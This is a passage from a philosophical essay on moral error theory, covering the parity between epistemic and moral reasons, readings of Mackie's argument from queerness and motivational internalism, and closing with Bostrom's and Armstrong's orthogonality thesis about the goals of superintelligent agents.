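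Opponents reply that these reductions lose something. Rowland uses Cuneo's case of Ella, who is psychologically fragile and wants only to be content. She stays content by refusing to think about anything disturbing, and she has extremely good evidence that her father has cancer. Believing this wouldn't help her get anything she wants. Most of us think she still has a reason to believe it, even if she has a better reason to protect herself by not thinking about it. So reasons for belief don't seem to depend on desires, or even on the general usefulness of true beliefs, which Hilary Kornblith had proposed as their basis. Olson can answer that Ella has the evidence whatever she wants, but then "she has a reason to believe it" can only mean that she has the evidence.

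Murphy's objection is harder to answer, because it uses Olson's own argument for the conceptual claim against him. Olson argued against Finlay that "it is morally wrong to cheat on your tax declaration" has more force than "it is bad manners to eat peas with a spoon", and that the best explanation is that the moral judgment claims a categorical reason. But "it is irrational to believe that Tony Blair is an alien" also has more force than the remark about peas. If the extra force is a sign of a categorical reason in the tax example, it should be a sign of one here too. Appealing to the function of belief doesn't help, since we can ask why we should care whether our beliefs function well, just as we can ask why we should care about etiquette.

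The appeal to functions may also prove too much. David Copp holds that morality helps people solve problems of living together. If reasons for belief consist in what makes beliefs function well, perhaps moral reasons consist in what makes a morality function well. Karl would then have a moral reason to stop stealing, and naturalist realism would be true instead of the error theory. Olson replies that we can learn at most about moral judgments from their function, whereas moral reasons also apply to actions and many other attitudes. Murphy answers that epistemic reasons apply to more than beliefs too, since evidence can give someone a reason to telephone a friend and ask a question.

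The error theorist would probably do better to concede that people who say "you ought to believe it" often claim that there is a categorical reason to believe it, and that they are mistaken. She does need to keep the notion of evidence, which still lets her say that Ella's father is almost certainly ill and that anyone who denies it is almost certainly wrong. Similarly, an argument can show what follows from its premises, or what they make likely, even if no one is obliged to accept the conclusion.

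This position is weakest in its account of probability. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* describes friends at a party whose Ouija board gets many ordinary questions wrong and then gives them lottery numbers. Even if the board has a magical connection to the right numbers, it is irrational for the friends to believe that the numbers will win. So a belief isn't reasonable just because it comes from a source of truth. An error theorist can reply that the numbers were improbable *on the friends' evidence*. But if that means that a reasonable person with their evidence would doubt the numbers, she is relying on the sort of fact she was trying to avoid. She can appeal to frequencies in the case of lotteries, but not for the claim that there are no irreducible reasons, because nobody has a sample of universes to count. She therefore still needs to explain what it means for the evidence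 to make her own theory probable.

### Keeping reasons for belief and dropping moral ones

In a 2014 article Christopher Cowie accepted that epistemic and moral reasons are equally queer but argued that we should believe only in the epistemic ones. He compared epistemic reasons to numbers. Some naturalists dislike abstract objects but accept numbers because science can't do without them, and they don't feel obliged to accept every other abstract object. Cowie thought we likewise have special grounds for accepting epistemic reasons, because denying that they exist is self-defeating, while denying moral reasons is not.

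*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* objects with a story about Alice, who rejects both ghosts and ghouls because they are spooky and she thinks spooky things don't exist. When science establishes that there are ghosts, she needs another ground for rejecting ghouls, such as that science has no use for them. Cowie likewise needs another ground for rejecting moral reasons. It can't be that denying them isn't self-defeating, because the same is true of almost everything, and we would have to give up tables too.

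This is a decisive objection to anyone who thinks that queer things can't exist. It is less damaging to Olson, who doesn't rely on queerness alone, just as Alice could say both that ghouls are spooky and that we don't need them to explain anything. Still, admitting irreducible favouring relations between evidence and beliefs weakens the argument from queerness. If the world already contains such relations, a moral reason is one more relation of a familiar kind. The error theorist can then no longer object that it is strange, and has to rely almost entirely on the claim that moral reasons explain nothing. Cowie seems to have moved in this direction in a 2019 book, where he suggests that error theorists could rest their case on considerations such as Harman's.

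### Reasons that come from other people's claims

An error theorist who wants to doubt moral reasons but keep epistemic ones would benefit from finding something odd that only moral reasons have. *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory* (Rowland 2020) proposes that moral reasons are odd because they depend on other people's authority. The idea comes from Stephen Darwall's example of Alice, who is standing on Beth's foot. Alice has a reason to move because pain is bad, and she would have it even if nobody could complain. She has another reason because Beth is entitled to demand that she move. Darwall calls reasons that depend on this kind of authority second-personal. By contrast, the evidence for dinosaurs gives us a reason to believe in them even if nobody has the authority to demand that we do.

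Rowland argues that wrongness requires second-personal reasons. At least typically, people can blame someone for acting wrongly, and when we blame someone, we suppose that somebody could legitimately have demanded otherwise. But if people have such authority over one another, they can also change one another's reasons at will, by promising, consenting or releasing someone from a promise. David Hume thought this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation. Rowland concludes that even someone who accepts categorical reasons should doubt second-personal reasons, because they are strange in a further way and because we should not posit new powers without need. That rule applies even to new things of a kind we already accept, such as the Loch Ness Monster, which would be another physical object.

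To explain the mystery, David Enoch suggests that a promise triggers a reason we already had to do whatever we promise. Similarly, a grocer who raises the price of avocados gives her customers a reason to buy fewer by triggering a reason they already had, to buy fewer if the price rose. Rowland replies that the grocer needn't intend to affect anyone's reasons, whereas a promise or a release works only because someone intends it to, and this direct dependence on the will is what Hume found mysterious.

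The argument is more convincing about promises than about cruelty. A baby can't demand anything or release anyone from a duty, and hurting her is wrong without anyone exercising a power to make it so. Rowland can still say that the baby has a claim on us and that such a claim is an extra kind of thing. But Hume's puzzle was about creating obligations at will, and it doesn't obviously extend to obligations that nobody created.

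The theory is also much milder than Mackie's or Olson's. It allows that Beth's pain may give Alice a categorical reason to move, whatever Alice wants. Rowland is attracted to the view that such reasons exist, based on what is good or bad, and that only second-personal reasons do not exist. On that view, Karl could have a categorical reason to stop stealing from the residents, although they would have no claim on him and his thefts would not be wrong.

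### No reasons of any kind

The remaining answer is to accept the parity between moral and epistemic reasons and deny that either kind exists, as Streumer (2017) does in *Unbelievable Errors*. His error theory covers even judgments about taking the means to one's ends. In *Why Jonas Olson Cannot Believe the Error Theory Either*, he urges Olson to accept that reasons for belief are irreducible too.

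The objection from our strongest convictions applies here too, since someone in terrible pain surely has a reason to believe that he is in pain. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* compares Streumer's case with Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nothing moves. A person who can't find the mistake in them may still be confident that there is one.

Streumer answers that we would find his theory incredible even if it were true, because nobody can believe it. Anyone who understands the theory sees that it implies there is no reason to believe it. People who believe something also believe what they take it to imply, so a believer in the theory would have to think there is no reason to believe it. But Streumer says nobody can believe something while thinking there is no reason to. He means full belief, held with great confidence, and allows that someone might be partly persuaded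 or might accept each step at a different time. He accepts that he can't believe the theory himself, and he thinks this undermines the objections to it.

Lillehammer and Möller (2015), in *We can believe the Error Theory*, find it implausibly strong to say that nobody can believe something while thinking that there is no reason to believe it. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* gives a likely counterexample. A teacher uses an ancient sceptical argument to convince a student that she has no reason to believe anything, but she will presumably still believe that she is in a classroom. Streumer can say that she doesn't *really* hold both beliefs, but he concedes that his use of "belief" is partly stipulative. If she can hold both in the ordinary sense, people can also believe the error theory in that sense, and Streumer's explanation of our resistance to the theory fails. *Error Theory,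 Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* argues that his defence would fail even if nobody could believe the theory.

Streumer seems right that a theory we cannot believe might be true. But our inability to believe it would not be evidence for it. At most, it could cancel some of the evidence against it, just as Olson's evolutionary explanation cancels some of the support for moral facts.

### Is "take the means to your ends" a categorical demand?

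A similar worry arises about hypothetical reasons, even though a person can escape them by wanting something else. If you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow and will pass only if you read the textbook tonight, your desire explains why you have a reason to read it and your neighbour doesn't. It is less clear why *anyone* with a desire has a reason to do what would satisfy it. If the explanation is a rule that everyone must take the means to their ends, whether or not they care about the rule, then every hypothetical reason depends on a categorical one.

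Olson answers that there is no such rule. When we say that you have a hypothetical reason to read the book, we mean that reading it would promote something you want. Murphy illustrates this with the M11, the motorway from London to Cambridge. Telling someone who wants to get to Cambridge that she should take the M11 amounts to claiming that it would help her get there. That is a fact about roads and her desires. She has no further duty to be consistent, and if she takes another road and ends up in Brighton, she has merely failed to get what she wanted.

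*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* replies that Olson's view then leaves no room for practical rationality. If you watch television instead of reading, Olson can say that you don't really want to pass, that you want to watch television more, or that you haven't grasped that you need the book. But none of these is what we mean when we call you irrational. So even a hypothetical reason must involve a favouring relation between your desire and your reading, and this relation doesn't depend on what you want. Matt Bedke also regards hypothetical reasons as irreducibly normative.

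The list of explanations seems incomplete. You might want to pass more than anything, know that you need the book, and still stay on the sofa because you are tired or because the next episode starts automatically. Olson can call this a breakdown, since your desire and knowledge would usually get you moving, and he can add that you will regret it tomorrow. But he can't say that you have violated a requirement that holds for every agent. People may well believe in such a requirement when they call one another irrational. If they do, an error theorist should say that they are mistaken about this too.

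She loses little by saying so. We can tell a poisoner which poison leaves no trace without thinking that anything counts in favour of his using it. The fact would be useful to him, and he can act on it, though he may have no reason in any weightier sense to do so. Olson and Streumer could agree about this fact even though they disagree about what "he has a reason to use it" means.

### Describing intelligence without reasons

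An error theorist who gives up every demand to reason well can still use the word "intelligent". We can count how often someone achieves their aims without assuming that any way of pursuing them is correct.

Take a chess engine, a program that chooses moves. Suppose that engine A plays a thousand games against engine B, wins 600, draws 300 and loses 100. If a draw counts as half a win, A has scored 750 points out of 1,000, or 0.75. Chess players turn such scores into differences in rating, and on the usual formula A's advantage is

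400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 points.

We can check this without asking whether A ought to win or has any reason to. The same is true of single moves. Suppose A wins 90 games in a hundred from a position when it takes the rook and 40 when it retreats. A commentator who says that A "should have taken the rook" may simply be reporting that difference, given that winning is the aim. He isn't accusing A of neglecting a duty, and he need not think it matters who wins. If someone had built an engine to lose as quickly as possible, we would measure its skill by how quickly it lost.

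A review of *The Normative Web* makes a similar point with the example of a book about fishing, which records which methods catch the most fish and what makes a creature good at catching them. A race of highly intelligent cows admires the book's accuracy but has no use for it, while equally intelligent seals find it fascinating and come to treat its facts as advice. The cows and the seals have read the same facts, and which methods catch the most fish doesn't depend on whether anyone wants fish.

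Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" for something broader than skill at chess, roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. We can count successes here too. For example, we can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days on which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. We don't have to say that she ought to believe her forecasts, so the disputes about epistemic reasons don't affect the result.

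To compare agents in general, we could list many tasks, give each a weight *w* for how much it counts, and add up an agent's success rates *s*:

Score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

We have to choose the tasks and their weights, and our choice will reflect what interests us. There may be no fact about whether a brilliant chess player who can't find her way home is more intelligent than a mediocre one who can. But if one agent does better than another at every task on the list, it scores higher whatever positive weights we choose.

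Some philosophers will say that this leaves out the most important part of intelligence, the ability to recognise what one has reason to do. They may think that a highly effective poisoner is missing something that any fully intelligent person would see. If they mean a categorical reason not to poison people, an error theorist will answer that no such reason exists, though she can still agree with them about how often his plans succeed.

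## Whether the queerness argument denies that moral facts must move every mind

A poisoner may know exactly how much his victims suffer. Some realists would say that he cannot also know that poisoning them is wrong, because anyone who knew this would feel some pull against doing it. On their view moral facts are necessarily motivating facts, which move every mind that recognises them. Mackie seems to reject this, since he thinks that nothing in the world has the power Plato ascribed to the Form of the Good. But he might be rejecting either of two claims:

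- (A) If there are moral facts, they move every mind that knows them.
- (B) There are facts that move every mind that knows them.

Brink rejects A because he believes in moral facts and thinks people can know them without being moved. An error theorist can accept A, reject B, and so conclude that there are no moral facts. Mackie may therefore agree with Plato about how objective values would affect people and disagree only about whether they exist.

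### Facts that move and facts that demand

Mackie calls objective values "intrinsically action-guiding", which can be read in two ways. On the moving reading, an objective value would motivate anyone who knew about it. On the demanding reading, it would direct people to act, and the direction would apply even to those who ignored it. A road sign also applies to drivers who ignore it, but its authority comes from the people who put it up, whereas an objective value's authority would not come from people.

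Mackie's remarks about Plato support the reading on which moral facts would have to move anyone who knew them. He says that Plato's rulers pursue the Good "by this knowledge alone, without any further motivation", and that the goodness of a thing not only directs whoever knows about it to pursue the thing but also "makes him pursue it". Berker's Harvard lecture notes quote the second remark and say it is natural to interpret Mackie as meaning that recognising an objective prescription necessarily motivates people.

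The demanding reading fits Clarke's idea that a situation can call for an action, and it fits Mackie's own account of his thesis. In *Ethics* he says his thesis about ethics is specifically the denial that any "categorically imperative element is objectively valid". He explained the disputed phrase in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that calling objective prescriptions intrinsically action-guiding means that the reasons they give an agent "are independent of that agent's desires or purposes", and he did not mention whether the agent feels anything.

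The 1982 remark is the best evidence for the demanding reading, because Mackie is defining his own term. But it can't show that he never had motives in mind, since near the end of the chapter in *Ethics* he says that objective values would have to be "intrinsically action-guiding and motivating". He would be repeating himself if "action-guiding" already meant "motivating", so he more likely thought that objective values would have two separate features and found both strange.

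### Brink against Garner and Joyce

Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, defended realism against Mackie partly by denying that moral facts must motivate everyone who knows them. According to *What's So Queer About Morality?*, he took Mackie to assume that "it is a conceptual truth that moral considerations provide sufficient motive for action", and replied that this is false and that realists need not believe it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) illustrates his view with a father who knows that the objective moral facts require him to kill his child but does not want to.

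The father is a good counterexample to the claim that moral knowledge always provides a *sufficient* motive. He is a weaker counterexample to the claim that it always provides some motive, because he may be moved by what he takes to be his duty but love his child more. To refute that second claim, Brink needs an example of someone who knows what morality requires and is entirely indifferent to it. Many people find such a person easy to imagine, though internalists do not.

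Garner (1990), in *On the genuine queerness of moral properties and facts*, thought that Brink had not addressed the main difficulty. Anyone who recognises a moral fact, he argued, recognises it as directing her to act in a certain way, "whether or not we are moved to obey the directions". Garner found this combination of objectivity and prescriptivity queer. A realist who stops claiming that moral facts move people is still committed to the combination, because she still believes in directions that nobody issued.

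Joyce agrees with Garner and adds that if motivational internalism had been the problem, it would have been odd for Mackie to focus on queer properties in the world. Internalism is about judgments, and Mackie never doubted that people make moral judgments. This counts heavily against Brink's suggestion that Mackie attacked internalism. It counts much less against the moving reading, because a fact with the power to move whoever knew it would be a queer thing in the world, whatever was true of judgments.

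A note in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* reports that Brink reads Mackie as appealing sometimes to a tie between moral facts and motives, and sometimes to a tie between moral facts and reasons. Garner and Joyce find only the tie to reasons. So the dispute is about whether Mackie's target includes motivation at all, and on that narrower question Brink seems to be right.

Garner and Joyce are right that the objection about reasons is more serious for realism than the one about motivation. A realist loses little by admitting that some people know what is wrong and don't care. To answer the objection about reasons, she must either defend categorical reasons or say that a wrongdoer like Karl, the manager who steals from the residents of his care home, may have no reason to stop. Brink takes the second option. In *Moral realism*, a critical notice of Brink's 1989 book, Copp (1991) argued that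 Brink's approach cannot explain the normativity of moral judgment.

A naturalist might instead argue that objective demands are common. *What's So Queer About Morality?* suggests biological functions as an example. A heart ought to pump blood, roughly because hearts that did so helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and this is true whatever anyone wants. But a surgeon who stops a heart to repair it hasn't defied a requirement. This "ought" describes what hearts are for and doesn't require anyone to do anything, so it is not much like what Garner found queer.

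### Hare's two worlds

R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgments are a kind of prescription, doubted there was anything here to argue about. He imagined one world with objective values in its fabric and another in which those values have been annihilated, with people in both worlds continuing to care about the same things. Hare thought "None whatever" was the only possible answer to the question of what difference there is between the two worlds.

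Mackie compares this with an old positivist argument. People could have exactly the same experiences in a world that contained only minds and their ideas as in a world that also contained tables and rocks, so positivists concluded that the two worlds don't really differ. Most of us think they do, because only one contains tables and rocks. Similarly, only the world with objective values contains something that "backs up and validates" some of the things people care about.

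He then says Hare has made the worlds look more alike than they are by starting with people who already have their concerns. Suppose Karl doesn't care about the residents at first. If there were objective values, Mackie thinks, Karl could come to care about them "merely by finding something out". Without objective values, he would have to develop "something new on the emotive side", which eighteenth-century writers would have called a passion or a sentiment.

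This is very close to a denial of B. Mackie holds that in a world without objective values, nobody acquires a new concern simply by learning how things are. It follows that no fact in such a world gives a new concern to every mind that learns it. Mackie claims more than he needs, since one mind that learned a fact and stayed indifferent would show that the fact doesn't move every mind.

But Mackie gives no argument for this in the passage. Perhaps any mind, however it was made, would want to help another creature on learning that it was in agony. On the moving reading, Mackie can answer that the agony would then be an objective value, or something just as queer, so by definition a world without such things contains no facts that would move every mind. On the demanding reading he can't say this, because the agony might move everyone without requiring anything of anyone. He would have to explain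 why removing the demands also removes every fact that moves people unaided.

A discovery may also cause Karl's new sentiment. He might overhear a resident crying over her missing savings and feel sorry for her for the first time. Mackie can accept this, because the pity is still additional to the knowledge. A mind incapable of pity could overhear the same thing, understand it perfectly and feel nothing. Mackie does not prove that such a mind is possible, but nothing in his description of the second world rules it out.

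Mackie's claim about the first world is weaker than Plato's. He says that people *could* acquire a concern by finding something out, not that everyone who found it out would. The guarantee that everyone would comes from his account of Plato, so the reply to Hare alone is not enough to show that Mackie accepted A.

### The argument about motives

On the moving reading, the argument from queerness goes like this:

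1. If there are moral facts, they move every mind that knows them, whatever it wanted before.
2. No fact moves every mind that knows it, whatever it wanted before.
3. So there are no moral facts.

Line 2 is the denial of B. Someone who accepts line 3 because of this argument has already accepted line 2, so she can't then cite the error theory as independent support for line 2. Similarly, if a detective clears a suspect because the suspect was in Paris on the night of the murder, she can't then use his innocence as evidence that he was in Paris.

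She might have other grounds for line 3, such as Olson's argument, but line 2 still wouldn't follow. Line 1 is the claim that moral facts would move everyone, which leaves open whether other facts would too. A world without moral facts might still contain facts of another sort, perhaps about beauty, that nobody could know without being moved.

The obvious support for line 2 is the Humean theory of motivation, which implies that knowing a fact will not move a mind that lacks the relevant desire. Mackie saw that this is less decisive than it looks. An opponent can say that Hume generalised from ordinary facts, such as the distance to the next town, and that values differ from these in their power to influence anyone who knows about them. Mackie thought Hume would then need the argument from queerness to reply that such values would be unlike anything else we are acquainted with.

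The argument from queerness contains a case for line 2. People learn distances, prices and the boiling points of liquids, and none of this moves them unless they want something. That is a reason to doubt that any fact works differently, whether or not there are moral facts. Its strength depends on how far we can generalise from distances and prices to the cases in dispute.

In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith names Mark Platts and John McDowell as realists who reject the Humean theory and think that beliefs alone can move people. On their view, we can't infer what it is like to see that an act is cruel from the fact that knowing a boiling point moves no one.

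Others compare values with colours. *The Argument from Queerness* describes a view on which to be valuable is to appear valuable to competent judges in favourable circumstances, much as to be red is to look red in standard conditions. If appearing valuable to someone includes motivating her, the view explains why values motivate competent judges. But values need not motivate every mind on this view, because a mind they leave unmoved may not be a competent judge.

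### The argument about reasons

On the demanding reading, the steps are different:

1. If there are moral facts, they give every agent a reason to act, whatever the agent wants.
2. No fact gives every agent such a reason.
3. So there are no moral facts.

The argument doesn't mention motives, and nothing about motives follows from it. Suppose that every mind that learned the date on which the universe will end felt an overwhelming urge to run. The date would be a necessarily motivating fact, but it need not count in favour of running, so line 2 could still be true. There could also be categorical reasons that everybody recognised without caring about them. Drawing a conclusion about motives from the absence of reasons therefore requires a premise that connects the two.

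Several philosophers have tied motivation to rationality. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that claims about reasons must be capable of motivating rational people, though she allowed that grief, rage or illness can interfere. Smith similarly argues that someone who judges it desirable to do something is either motivated to do it or irrational.

Smith argues that we decide which option is desirable *in order to* choose it, and that this would make no sense if we could reach the verdict and coherently think "so what?" Adding a general desire to do what is desirable doesn't help. A further judgment, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, would have to connect that desire with deliberation, and we could say "so what?" to that judgment as well. Smith accepts that tired or despairing people may see clearly what would be good and have no wish to do it. He calls them irrational in the sense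 that a perfectly rational agent's thinking would be free of such interference, and compares them with people too exhausted to draw an obvious inference.

Smith takes his main challenge from Philippa Foot's comparison with etiquette. Someone may know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter, reply in the first person anyway, and be perfectly rational. She recognises the norm without embracing it. Smith has to explain why people can't do the same with moral norms. He answers that our reasons for our moral beliefs are also reasons for being morally motivated. The residents' fear and loss should both convince Karl that his thefts are wrong and make him want to stop. A book of etiquette can convince the letter-writer that the rule exists without giving her any reason to want to follow it.

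This is a real difference between the two cases, but an error theorist won't accept that the residents' loss gives Karl a reason to want to stop if he wants nothing that stopping would bring him. The loss would then be a reason for him only if there were categorical reasons, which she denies. She can agree that people who condemn Karl *think* of the loss as a reason for him, without agreeing that a man who knows about it and doesn't want to stop is irrational.

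Whether known reasons move every rational mind also depends on what "rational" means. If a rational mind is by definition one that responds properly to reasons, the claim is true because we wouldn't call an unmoved mind rational, but it implies nothing about minds that are merely very good at prediction and planning. If "rational" means good at prediction and planning, the claim is a substantive one about such minds, and Smith's examples don't support it. Fatigue and despair interfere with desires that people would otherwise have, whereas Karl may be rested and cheerful and still not care.

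Suppose the connection holds anyway. It still doesn't help anyone who wants to argue from the error theory to the denial of B, because it says that reasons bring motives with them. If there are no categorical reasons, it doesn't follow that nothing else moves every rational mind. If every poodle is a dog and there are no poodles in the park, there may still be dogs in the park. The connection is useful in the opposite direction:

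1. If a fact gives every agent a reason to act, it moves every rational mind that recognises it.
2. No fact moves every rational mind that recognises it.
3. So no fact gives every agent a reason to act.

This is an argument for the error theory, and Joyce's has a similar structure. He defends what he calls Mackie's Platitude, that if someone morally ought to do something, she has a reason to do it. *What's So Queer About Morality?* attributes to him an expanded version, in which she is also practically irrational if she doesn't do it. Joyce points out that it would be odd to tell someone that she ought to do something but has no reason to. That supports the simple platitude but not the claim about irrationality, since a person may fail to act on a reason because she has a stronger one. In any case, to conclude that there are no categorical reasons, Joyce must first claim that well-informed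 people who reason correctly can still want different things.

Arguing in the other direction requires the premise that whatever moves every rational mind gives everyone a reason. Philosophers who think that reasons consist in what would move all rational minds can accept this premise, but Olson can't, because on his account an irreducibly normative favouring relation doesn't consist in what would move rational minds.

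### Knowing moral facts when there are none

Suppose a teacher promises a prize to every pupil who scores more than 100 per cent in a test, and nobody does. The statement "every pupil who scored more than 100 per cent received a prize" is then true, because no pupil did so and went without a prize. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

If the error theory is true, "everyone who knows a moral fact is moved by it" is true in the same way. For every mind *m* and every moral fact *f*,

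if *m* knows *f*, then *f* moves *m*.

If there are no moral facts, no mind can know one and stay unmoved, so A has no exceptions. The error theory therefore doesn't refute A but makes it vacuously true of the actual world. "Nobody who knows a moral fact is moved by it" is vacuously true as well, so A's truth in this sense doesn't show that moral knowledge motivates.

Brink has a better claim to have refuted A, because he believes in moral facts and can offer examples of people who know them and don't care. The error theorist can't use his examples, because anyone who says that a person knows what is right and doesn't care has to assume that something is right. According to her, the father who seems to know that he must kill his child has only a false belief.

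A may instead be a claim about what moral facts would do if there were any. The error theorist's answer then depends on whether she thinks moral facts are possible. If she thinks they are, she can ask what people would be like in a world that contained them, but she will have to rely on her conceptual claim to answer. If she thinks they are impossible, then on the usual theories of such conditionals, "if there were moral facts, they would move everyone" and "if there were moral facts, they would move nobody" are both true. In either case, she can't infer from the absence of moral facts which kind of fact is absent.

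### False moral beliefs that move people

A forester named Ivo leaves an old oak standing because he thinks it would be wrong to fell it. The error theorist says that his belief is untrue, but he still acts on it. *The Argument from Queerness* develops cases like this one into a general objection to the moving reading. Suppose two situations seem exactly the same to an agent, but it is right for her to do something in one and not in the other. Presumably she would have the same belief and the same motive in both. What moves her must therefore be her own attitude, and there is nothing incoherent about an attitude that moves the person who has it.

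Plato could reply that someone who really sees the Good is in a different state from someone who only seems to see it, and that only the first is certain to pursue it. He would then have to explain why the deceived person, who can't tell the difference, would be any less eager. If he can't, the objection implies that facts play very little part in moving anyone. It also undermines line 1 of the argument about motives, since a moral fact would be no more responsible for Ivo's restraint than an illusion of one.

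If motivational internalism is true, a moral belief moves every mind that sincerely holds it, even in a world without moral facts. On the view Smith favours, to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that we would be disposed to favour it under suitable conditions. He thinks this explains why moral beliefs and desires go together. But he notes that someone could accept this analysis, deny that any such judgment is true, and so hold an error theory in Mackie's spirit. The link between belief and desire would then be part of moral concepts, and nothing in the world would have to match those concepts.

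According to *What's So Queer About Morality?*, Garner held that even someone who mistakenly believes that she recognises a moral fact thereby has a justifying reason to act. If she has that reason whatever she wants, then the false moral beliefs that such an error theorist attributes to people would generate the very reasons the theorist denies. *What's So Queer About Morality?* objects to Garner on different grounds, that a false belief may never have the kind of warrant that knowledge requires. That seems beside the point, because whether a belief gives someone a reason to act is a separate question from whether it could amount to knowledge. The error theorist should say only that Ivo *believes* he has a categorical reason to spare the oak, which explains what he does just as well as his having one would.

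### Mackie's answer

Mackie denies B. He finds it incredible that anything could have the power of Plato's Good, and his reply to Hare assumes that without objective values people don't acquire new concerns by discovery alone. But his denial of B is one of the premises he uses to argue that there are no objective values, rather than something he derives from that conclusion. The evidence for it is the Humean theory of motivation and the observation that ordinary facts don't move people unaided.

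He also appears to accept A as a claim about *objective* values. Whether he accepts it about moral facts depends on which interpretation of him is correct. On the standard reading, moral facts would have to be objective, so they would move everyone who knew them, but none exist. If *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* is right, he thinks moral facts exist and depend on human concerns. Someone could then know that breaking a promise is wrong, in the only sense in which it is wrong, and be unmoved because he doesn't share those concerns. On that interpretation, A is false of moral facts, and Mackie has given a reason for thinking so, though as a subjectivist who believes that some actions are wrong.

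### Olson's answer

Olson's argument concerns only the demand. He sets aside the argument from motivation, and none of his own five steps is about what anyone would feel. If Tom's distress were an irreducible reason for Nadia not to mock his stammer, she might know this whether or not it moved her. Olson's argument is the same either way, so it doesn't settle A.

Olson's theory doesn't settle B either. His explanation of moral belief requires that believing in inescapable reasons usually affects how people behave. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he seems to accept that strong emotions support moral judgments, and he is attracted to the view that a moral claim also conveys a command to the hearer. Neither would do much to a mind that lacked the emotions and had no inclination to obey. But Olson doesn't argue that such a mind is possible, and his case against moral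 facts doesn't depend on it. Someone who wants to use his theory to show that no fact moves every mind would have to add the Humean theory of motivation, and could do that without mentioning moral facts.

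## The orthogonality thesis and the objection from moral facts

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. It would be a problem for the thesis if some fact motivated every mind that knew it, because a mind that knew enough might then be unable to keep certain goals.

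Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which we can measure without deciding whether anyone has categorical reasons. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, although he suffers like anyone else when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that the man could still be intelligent, since he may be extremely good at planning how to get what he wants.

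The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent may need some processing power before a goal affects its decisions enough to count as its own. An intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might soon stop being intelligent.

### Which agents are possible

Bostrom's claim is about which agents are logically possible, so it doesn't establish which goals the first superintelligent machines are likely to have. He says in a footnote that it might still be hard to give a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

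Some criticisms of the orthogonality thesis are about what is likely. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits. If he is right, most highly intelligent systems might respond to moral considerations. Exceptions would still be possible, so the thesis could be true, though Dung grants that such a pattern would go against its spirit.

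*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved creatures learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence is full of values from the start. This may be true of animals, but it doesn't show that it would be true of a mind with another origin. Also, an animal's interest in its own survival is not a moral fact.

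*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a forum essay, accepts that a genius devoted to paperclips is possible and that no moral argument could compel every mind. But it argues that such a genius would have to keep translating its advanced physics into terms of paperclips, and might lose to rivals that simply valued greater intelligence. One commenter replied that ants have been enormously successful without being clever. Even if the essay is right about which goals would survive competition, a machine that valued only its own intelligence would be no more moral than one that valued only paperclips.

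### Armstrong's narrower version

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. The exceptions are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and goals that are too complex to use. An agent that needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was could not achieve much. Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

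Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises any reward signal we specify, though no computer could run it. He imagines an agent with similarly impossible resources that designs the best machine for pursuing its goal in our world. If the agent would succeed, the machine it designs can exist, even though the agent itself can't.

Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that there is some goal G that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. Armstrong draws out what else she must accept:

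- A designer with unlimited time, resources and intelligence, who also had goal G, would fail to build an efficient machine that pursued it.
- A human society that badly wanted to build such a machine would fail even if it had a million years and enormous resources.
- No course of training or evolution could produce one.
- A rich human society that was determined to achieve G could not do so, because the society would itself be such an algorithm.

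Armstrong finds all of this extraordinarily hard to believe, especially the last point, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. Some societies have pursued dreadful goals efficiently. An opponent could answer that their members didn't know the moral facts, or that they wanted those goals only as a means to wealth or glory. She could also accept the other consequences, and hold that every machine the engineers built would abandon G once it was clever enough to see that G was wrong, and that a million years of work would not change this. Armstrong has shown how much she has to believe, but someone convinced that moral knowledge can change an agent's goals in this way may be willing to believe it.

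Armstrong defends a weaker claim about machines that people could build, which is that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on their goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this sounds as if a clever machine were about equally likely to have any goal. The objection is fair, since "little constraint" can mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that few are improbable. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and he says the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence alone will not give a machine good goals.

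### Moral facts that no intelligent mind could ignore

Suppose that a paperclip-making machine would find out that it is wrong to kill people for the iron in their blood, and that finding this out would stop it. The objection from moral facts generalises this:

1. There are moral facts.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Any agent that knew them would be moved to act on them.
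4. That motive would outweigh anything else the agent wanted.
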